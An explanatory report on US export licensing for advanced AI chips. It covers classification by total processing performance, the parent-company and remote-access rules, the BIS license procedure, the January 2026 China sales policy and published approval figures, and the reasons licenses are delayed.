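# Export licensing for advanced AI chips, and private sureties as an alternative

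## Which AI chips need an export license, and for which buyers?

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialized chips, most of which the US firm Nvidia designs and Taiwanese factories make. The United States treats these chips as strategic goods, so a seller needs a license to ship them to certain countries, or to certain companies in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licenses and enforces export controls. The requirement is meant to keep the chips from China and other restricted buyers, but it also delays buyers who don't intend to pass them on. Critics of the delay have looked for alternatives: approving trusted buyers in advance, using technical means to check where chips are, or having a private surety (a firm that promises to pay if another party breaks an obligation)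 stand behind the buyer.

All of these would change how a buyer gets permission. Whether a buyer needs permission depends on what the chip can do, where it is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Since November 19, 2026, it has also depended on who will use the chip over a network.

### Why the controls exist and how they grew

BIS justified the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by saying that advanced chips help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly through supercomputers and partly through AI models that improve the designs. It said the Chinese government wants the chips to overtake the militaries of the United States and its allies. The document also records a constituent's warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, some of them Chinese,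 would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep these as focused as possible. Policy has since shifted back and forth between concern about China's military and concern about losing sales to foreign competitors.

The controls began in October 2022, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced license requirements for advanced chips, and computers containing them, going to China. A year later BIS rewrote the technical test, widened the list of countries and added the parent-company test, effective November 17, 2023. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI chips, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures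 for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed the checks that chip factories make on their customers. That same month the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world and set country-by-country quotas of computing power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not yet rescind it. In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 going from the United States to China, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May it issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In November it rescinded the Diffusion Rule and issued a narrower set of controls, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim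 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear trend toward expansion, though "in fits and starts".

### Export, reexport and transfer

The licensing rules for AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it a new user or use within one foreign country. For example, shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export, sending it on to Jakarta is a reexport, and selling it to another firm in Jakarta is an in-country transfer. Each step can need its own license, and whoever takes a step is responsible for getting any license it requires, even if they had no part in the original sale.

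Renting out a chip's computing power fits badly into this scheme, because the chip stays where it is. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a rack of controlled chips could therefore rent the same rack in a third country, as long as it downloaded no controlled software or technology. BIS held this position until November 2026.

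### How BIS classifies a chip

Every item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips come under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Some products already have a number for another reason, such as encryption hardware (5A002). For those, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" that cover versions containing a controlled chip, so a buyer can't avoid the controls by ordering a finished server instead of loose chips.

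Within 3A090, paragraph .a holds the most powerful chips, paragraph .b a band of weaker ones and paragraph .c high-bandwidth memory. The main measure for sorting processors is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Chipmakers usually advertise a speed that already includes this doubling, so in practice one can multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

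A chip can do more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long ones, so the formula multiplies by bit length to put the speeds on a common scale. A US tariff text reproduced by the customs broker Gomsa (2026) contains the same formula and an example in which a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts, and if it has several processing units, their values are added together.

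Now take the H200. Nvidia rates it at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia's brochures also give an 8-bit figure of 3,958 trillion, but that assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, while TPP uses the "dense" figure. The result agrees with the government's rounded figure. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or about 15,800 each.

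Paragraph .a covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. This density test stops a buyer from assembling the same power out of many small, efficient chips. It replaced a test in the 2022 version of 3A090, which also considered how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. That test failed because Nvidia slowed the connection on the models it sold to China. BIS also rewrote the entry in response to a complaint from one company or group that only a small circle of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that everyone else would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculation.

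### Chips that never enter the United States

Most Nvidia processors are made in Taiwan and can be shipped from there to Kuala Lumpur, for example, without passing through the United States. BIS regulates such shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on such technology. Makers of advanced chips rely on American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly all leading-edge chips, regardless of who designs them.

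BIS extended the rule for advanced chips beyond China in 2023, and the Diffusion Rule made it worldwide. In November 2026, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope. Morrison Foerster calls keeping that scope a major development.

Under the January 2025 due diligence rule, chip factories must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a and are for data centers, unless they can show otherwise in one of several ways. The risk is that a Chinese chip designer will place orders through a shell company. In the November 2026 rule, BIS removed some of these options for designers in countries where AI chips already need a license, and for designers whose parent companies are headquartered there.

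### Why the buyer's parent matters

Under BIS's 2023 rule, a license is necessary for any entity with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. This report calls such an entity a restricted-country company. The rule covers these companies wherever they take delivery, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and receiving the chips there. Perkins Coie, writing about the Diffusion Rule, counted 22 countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

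The parent test became hard to find in the regulations. BIS first placed it in section 744.23, among the controls on particular users. The Diffusion Rule then moved the part covering the most powerful chips to section 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, exporters had reason to wonder whether the parent test still applied.

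On May 31, 2026, BIS wrote in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered the parent test, because the test predates that rule. The license requirement had been in force since November 17, 2023 and applied in every destination outside the United States. Two and a half weeks later, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products that contain such chips.

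It is unclear how much the year of doubt mattered. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia*, cited a Reuters report in which one unnamed source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it the requirement by letter. Both statements can be true, since server makers and resellers also sell Nvidia's chips and a letter to Nvidia would not obviously bind them. Still, one anonymous estimate is weak evidence. BIS did not order anyone to switch off chips that had already arrived, and bona fide data center operators could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

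An exporter has to look through a buyer's ownership chain to find out which company sits at the top. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advises sellers to identify the parent company before shipment, using buyers in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) goes further and recommends tracing the ultimate beneficial owners, the people who in the end own or control the firm. As worded, the test concerns headquarters, not shareholdings, so a Chinese minority investor does not by itself turn a Malaysian company into a restricted-country company.

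### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued the latest rule as an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. It came into force on November 19, 2026, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI" because an executive order changed the official term, but the chips are the same.

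#### Five more countries

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to places or users that their authorization does not allow. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. No license is needed under this rule for buyers with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent if the exporter files certain reports.

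Morrison Foerster explains that BIS restored the license requirements that applied to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the Diffusion Rule. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns for the United States, including much of Central Asia and the Gulf. The 2023 rule left out any country that is also in group A:5 or A:6, which contain allies and close partners. Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, a German or Japanese company's location does not trigger a license requirement when it buys chips for its own use at home.

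#### Remote access

The second main provision now requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to restricted-country companies. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The provision closes much of the gap that BIS's cloud opinions had left. BIS will review license applications case by case.

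The law regulates the chip rather than the rental. BIS has not declared cloud service to be an export, and Wiley concludes that BIS narrowed its old position without overturning it. Suppose a data center in Norway bought its chips for Norwegian customers and two years later signs up a large Chinese client. The chips have not moved, but the change in their use counts as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a little American content does not apply, because BIS set no minimum American content for this control. Chips that stay in the United States seem to fall outside the provision, since an in-country transfer by definition takes place in a foreign country and BIS describes the provision as a restriction on overseas data centers.

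"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. With 15,832 for each H200,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so 757 H200s stay just under the line and 758 cross it. That is 95 servers of the common eight-chip type. A chip with twice the H200's performance would reach the line at 379. Beside the 50,000 or so high-end chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country under its basic quota, 758 is a small number. It leaves room for a university group or a start-up but not for a company that wants to train a leading model.

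TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing capacity a customer has at one time, not its total computation. A Chinese firm that rents 700 H200s for a year gets far more computation than one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second firm exceeds the threshold. An operator also can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips among data centers that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, because these count together. Three such sites with 300 H200s each for Chinese clients count as 900. Morrison Foerster urges companies to send BIS comments on both the threshold and the method for adding up capacity.

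The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS exempts them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how a chip is used. A chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so an operator who relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

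Data centers that already provided computing power above the threshold to restricted-country companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is probably the most disputed part of the rule. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, while Morrison Foerster describes some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements as significant but contestable. The operators have a fair point, because BIS had told the public twice that cloud computing lay outside the EAR. Their case is weaker for services that continue after the deadline, because by then they will have had notice.

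#### The end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions (standing permissions to ship without an individual license), and the control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. This changed little day to day for most exporters, since nobody had enforced the rule, but it ended the mismatch between the requirements in the regulations and those in BIS's announcements.

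### Permits from other governments

Even when the US has licensed a sale, the buyer must still follow its own country's rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. A Malaysian company may therefore depend on a BIS license to receive its chips, and then need permission from both governments to send them to another country.

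### Typical buyers

The table covers H200-class chips under the rules in force in early December 2026. It omits other US restrictions, such as sanctions and the Entity List, which is BIS's list of named foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply for reasons specific to each party.

| Buyer and use | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US company, data center in Texas | No | Nothing leaves the country |
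| Chinese company, data center in China | Yes | Destination and headquarters |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Parent test, since November 2023; destination too, since November 2026 |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Parent test alone |
| Malaysian company, data center in Malaysia | Yes | One of the five countries added in November 2026 |
| US cloud company, own data center in Malaysia | No, if the exporter files the reports | Exclusion for US-headquartered buyers |
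| Saudi company, data center in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Country Group D:4 |
| German company, data center in Germany, European customers | No | No restricted destination, parent or customer |
| The same German company, renting 500 H200s to a Chinese company | No | About 7,900,000 TPP, below the threshold |
| The same German company, renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company to train AI models | Yes | About 15,800,000 TPP, above the threshold |
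| The same German company, renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations only | No | Exemption for commercial recommender systems |

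## What happens to a license application between filing and shipment?

Suppose a server maker in California wants to sell 250 servers containing 2,000 H200 chips to a data center company in Malaysia. The server maker now needs a license, and its application goes through the same stages as one for machine tools or dangerous viruses, because the EAR set one procedure for everything they cover.

That procedure dates from December 5, 1995, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The details are in *Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR. Under these rules, even a case escalated to the President should reach the President within 90 days, though actual waits have been longer.

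### Filing

For a shipment from the United States, the exporter must hold the license, so the California company has to file the application rather than the Malaysian buyer. If the servers ship from Taiwan instead, a US agent may hold the license on behalf of a foreign company, and both are then responsible for it.

The exporter applies through BIS's online system, describing the chips and stating their classification, quantity, value and intended use. The exporter also names the buyer, any intermediaries, the final recipient and the user. BIS relies on these statements. If one turns out to be false or misleading, the license is void from the day BIS issued it.

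BIS estimates that the basic form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That can't include finding out who owns the Malaysian company and who its customers are, which is most of the work.

The legal clock starts when BIS registers the application by entering it into its processing system. If defects in the form prevent registration, BIS tries to contact the applicant and returns the form if it can't reach them. An applicant who files again starts from day zero.

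### Review and disagreement

BIS has nine days to confirm the classification and ask for anything missing. By the end of that period, it must return the application because the sale needs no license, approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. Under Part 750, BIS should decide as many applications as it can without referral, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Energy mostly reviews nuclear items. BIS controls AI chips for "regional stability", a main concern of Defense and State.

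The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite a basis in both statute and regulation. If a department misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair weighs the recommendations and decides alone. The applicant can present information there in person, in an open session. After that, only the departments can appeal. An appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy must come from a Senate-confirmed official, and a further appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, must come from the head of the department. Both bodies decide by majority vote. A department that loses at the Board can appeal to the President.

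| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments send recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department head may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

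The time limits for the individual steps add up to the overall deadline of 90 days, so a case that uses every step has no slack. If the departments agree, the review should end around day 39. The 90 days run only until a case reaches the President, who has no deadline.

### What stops the clock

Several events don't count toward the 90 days:

- **Questions to the applicant.** The clock stops while BIS waits for more information, or while the applicant considers conditions that BIS has proposed. Formally the applicant has to agree to the delay, but a company that wants a license has little reason to refuse. If a reviewing department asks for something missing from the file, that wait doesn't count either.
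- **Pre-license checks.** US officials may look into the Malaysian company to confirm that it exists, is reliable and has described its plans truthfully. BIS or another agency must ask for the check within five days of deciding that it is necessary, and officials must report their analysis within five days, but the visit itself has no time limit. If the company or the Malaysian government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.
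- **Assurances from another government.** BIS may want a foreign government to promise that the buyer will use the chips properly. The Secretary of State has 10 days to make the request. The foreign government can take as long as it likes.
- **Consultations and notice to Congress.** Some international arrangements require the United States to consult its partners first, and some sales require notice to Congress.

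A case can therefore take half a year and still comply with the 90-day rule. A reviewing department that misses its deadline counts as consenting, but nothing in Part 750 grants the applicant a license when BIS misses its own.

### How much the applicant has to prove

The EAR also set the starting point for review. Under a presumption of approval, the government needs a specific reason to refuse, such as doubts about the buyer. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception, even if its record is clean. Case-by-case review has no default outcome, so the decision depends on the buyer, the use and any conditions the rules attach.

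The starting point also matters when departments disagree, because an official who opposes a sale has to cite a regulation, and a presumption of denial is one. A presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying, since few spend money on an application they expect to lose. BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year for this reason when it moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026.

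### Refusals, licenses and conditions

If BIS intends to deny an application, it must write to the applicant within five days of the decision. The letter gives the legal basis, the specific considerations as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant by the 45th day after the letter that it has changed its mind, the denial becomes final without further notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

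An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and dollar value, normally for four years. The California company can ship no more than 2,000 chips under its license, although the total price can be up to 10% higher than planned. It can't transfer the license to another company without BIS's written approval.

BIS may add conditions to the license, such as requiring the buyer not to resell the chips, to report when they arrive, or to let US officials inspect them. The exporter must send the conditions in writing to everyone they bind and, if the license requires it, collect signed acknowledgments. It must also keep records of its shipments.

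Some of the default license terms are loose for goods as portable as chips. Under Part 750, a buyer can change its address within the same country without anyone having to notify BIS, and approved users on the same license can generally pass the items among themselves. BIS can close these gaps by adding conditions to the license, but it doesn't do so automatically. The conditions also lapse if the government later stops requiring a license for the item, although the buyer remains liable for earlier violations.

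BIS's strongest power is to suspend or revoke any license without notice. It can stop a shipment at any stage and order goods already at sea returned or unloaded at the next port. Revocation has much less effect once the chips are in a data center in Johor.

### The January 2026 rule

Policy changed most for China in 2026. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS added the policy to the EAR on January 15, 2026.

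#### Which chips, and by which route

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters because a chip running a language model must read much of the model's weights from memory for each word it produces, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic.

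The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, fits easily. AMD's MI325X barely does. AMD rates it at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

2,615 × 8 = 20,920,

which is 80 points under the limit. BIS names both chips as examples, and it probably chose the limit with the MI325X in mind. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well outside: a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

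Case-by-case review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A shipment from Taiwan straight to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial, and so did a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. As a result, Tencent had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in China than for the same chips abroad.

It also meant that a seller had to bring H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States before sending them on to China. On entry, the chips were subject to a tariff of 25% of their customs value. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this tariff was part of the China arrangement. It is formally a charge on imports but in effect a price for permission to export, and lawyers disagree about whether the government may charge for that permission.

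#### Protecting American supply

Some of the certifications an applicant must make concern the supply of chips in the United States, not how China will use them. The applicant must show that the exports won't delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for its advanced chips. It must also show that the exports won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans.

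The rule also caps total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of shipments to US customers. BIS expresses this cap in units in the rule's introduction and in total TPP in the legal text, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. Suppose a company has shipped 1,000,000 of a chip to US customers since launch. It can then ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau in total. If it has already shipped 300,000 there, it can ship 200,000 more.

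The calculation includes every US sale since the chip came out, so the allowance doesn't shrink as American buyers move on to newer models. The cap is therefore loosest for older chips that sold well. That suits a policy of keeping China a generation behind, but it only weakly limits total computing power.

#### Testing

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the performance of the chips in every shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee, and no company from a restricted country can control it. It can test a sample it picks from the batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason, and the exporter then has to find another.

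The test prevents a seller from passing off a more powerful chip as an H200, but it can't show where the chip will be a year later.

#### Customers and remote users

The remaining conditions deal with what happens in China. The applicant confirms that the chips aren't for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access. It describes to BIS the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers. It also lists the intended cloud customers who are in, or have their ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

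Buyers that rent out computing power face further limits. They may not pass model weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give barred parties direct or indirect access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

It is hard to see how Alibaba, for example, could fully comply with this condition. The company runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. If it trained one of those models on licensed H200s and published the weights, unlisted users could get them, which the condition, read literally, forbids. Keeping every barred party from using a chatbot with millions of users would be even harder.

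#### The case for the policy and the trouble with enforcing it

BIS defended the change as necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It argued that the conditions would keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's and give the government a clearer view of what companies export. It said little about how selling chips to a rival strengthens American leadership. The usual argument is that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reported that the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

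Enforcement is the weak point. BIS can check the supply figures, the 50% cap and the laboratory tests against records in the United States. For remote access, trained models and military use, it depends mainly on documents that the seller gets from the buyer, and both of them want the sale to go through. BIS says in the rule that it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it can inspect a data center in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. A false certification voids the license and exposes the exporter to penalties, so Nvidia has a strong reason not to lie but less reason to find out whether its customer has lied.

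### What BIS approved

Licensing data are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish the records for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts the number approved at 879,868.

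The records cover December 2025 through May 2026, starting some weeks before the January rule. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked for. It didn't necessarily refuse the rest, since some requests may have been pending or may have overlapped. In six months, BIS approved more than 17 times as many chips for China as the Diffusion Rule's basic quota would have allowed a country. If the 50% cap applied to all the approvals, the sellers must have shipped at least 1.76 million chips of the same models to American customers.

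The committee objected mainly to the buyers. All four companies above are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to facilitate its sales.

The first objection points to a real gap in the rule. An applicant has to rule out "military end users" as the EAR define them, and companies on the Entity List. The Pentagon keeps a separate list, and being on it doesn't by itself disqualify a buyer. The Pentagon could therefore consider Tencent a Chinese military company while another department accepts it as a customer. The second objection is harder to judge, because "possible" fronts may turn out to be ordinary intermediaries.

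### What reached China

U.S. records list the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records don't confirm any deliveries, but they end in May, so later deliveries wouldn't appear in them.

The Chinese news outlet Caixin, in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), reports that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said in mid-July that H200s had begun to reach China in very limited numbers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and systems from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. These sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter.

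Nvidia did not say how many chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000, or 9% of the number BIS had approved by May.

Much of the holdup came from Beijing. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports to the mainland. It said several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each in recent months, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. In July the technology publication The Information had reported that Chinese officials might allow fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to use the chips for training and to run finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

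The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, more than seven times the company's licensed sales to China for the quarter. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales earlier or not yet booked them, resellers may have bought chips through other channels, or the two sources may be wrong. Since US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, any licensed chips there have already completed the export that BIS approved and lack only Chinese permission.

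Chinese companies evidently want H200s. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Beijing's reluctance gives some support to the American argument about dependence, because the Chinese government seems to fear the dependence that supporters of the sales hope for. But the sales can't produce much dependence while Beijing blocks them.

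On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and Caixin sees the new management as much more cautious about China. The board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

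Meanwhile the largest Chinese buyers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker processor that is easier to get because it stays within the US export limits. At list price the orders come to more than $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in its last reported quarter.

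## Why do legitimate buyers wait?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes an average waiting time for export applications as a whole but none for AI chips. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS decided about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average. BIS considers this fast, since the legal benchmark is 90 days. Nearly all of the increase since 2023, the year critics use for comparison, came in 2024, when the average rose from 38 days to 60. That was before the Trump administration took office, so the staff losses and policy changes of 2025 can't have caused it.

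The average also covers only finished cases, so an agency can hold its hardest cases indefinitely and still report a low average. Suppose BIS decides 900 applications in 40 days each and leaves another 100 undecided. The published average is 40 days. If BIS decides the other 100 after a year, the average for all 1,000 becomes 72.5 days.

### What exporters report

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters through three trade associations between January and March 2026. Its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, draws on substantive answers from 31 companies. Among those that reported review times, 56% reported an average above 180 days, and a third reported an average of 300 days or more. Only 22% reported an average within the legal limit.

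CSIS also found that 76% of the companies that gave a figure had more than $10 million in exports delayed. About a third of companies declined to give one. The percentages are consistent with 13 companies out of 17. One company reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier that it couldn't verify.

A company that has waited a year for a license has more reason to answer the CSIS survey than one whose licenses arrived on time, as CSIS acknowledges. Nearly all the companies that responded were large, and about two-thirds were in the semiconductor industry. Most sold mainly to China, and the median review time for those companies was 210 days, compared with 135 days for the seven others. The shorter figure is probably the better guide for a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil, though it comes from very few companies.

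The US-China Business Council, a trade group for American companies that do business with China, ran its own survey in July 2026. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66% of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. This survey also had 31 respondents, some of them in energy and health care, and some questions got only about 20 answers. Because one old application may be enough to put a company among the 66%, the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of applications are late.

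The 76-day average often mentioned in press coverage of AI chips comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association. It covers licenses its members received in the first half of 2025 for older chips and cutting-edge circuits going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report reprinted by Transport Topics. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* repeated the number as if it were BIS's general turnaround time, but it is neither that nor an average for AI chips. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the user is on a US blacklist. If so, the average describes unusual cases.

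| Who measured | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | All exports, applications decided in 2025 | Average of 62 days |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Chips of many kinds for allied countries, first half of 2025 | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS | Technology exports, each company's own average | Over 180 days for 56% of companies |
| US-China Business Council | All exports, applications still pending | Three months or more for 66% of companies |
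| Nobody | AI chips alone | No published average |

A bill in Congress would supply the data missing from the last row. According to CongressDocket's *H.R. 8289*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to report average and median times every quarter, by country and by classification number. The department would also have to report how many applications were on hold.

### Fewer people for more applications

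Export Administration is the part of BIS that handles licensing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that office's staffing in *Export Controls* (2025). Export Administration had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications BIS processed each year rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to 174. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017.

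Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees had left by April 2026, according to Bloomberg, which checked LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website and interviewed staff. Its sources said those who left included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Companies in the CSIS survey complained of long waits before BIS assigned an officer to their application, and of officers who didn't know enough about semiconductors.

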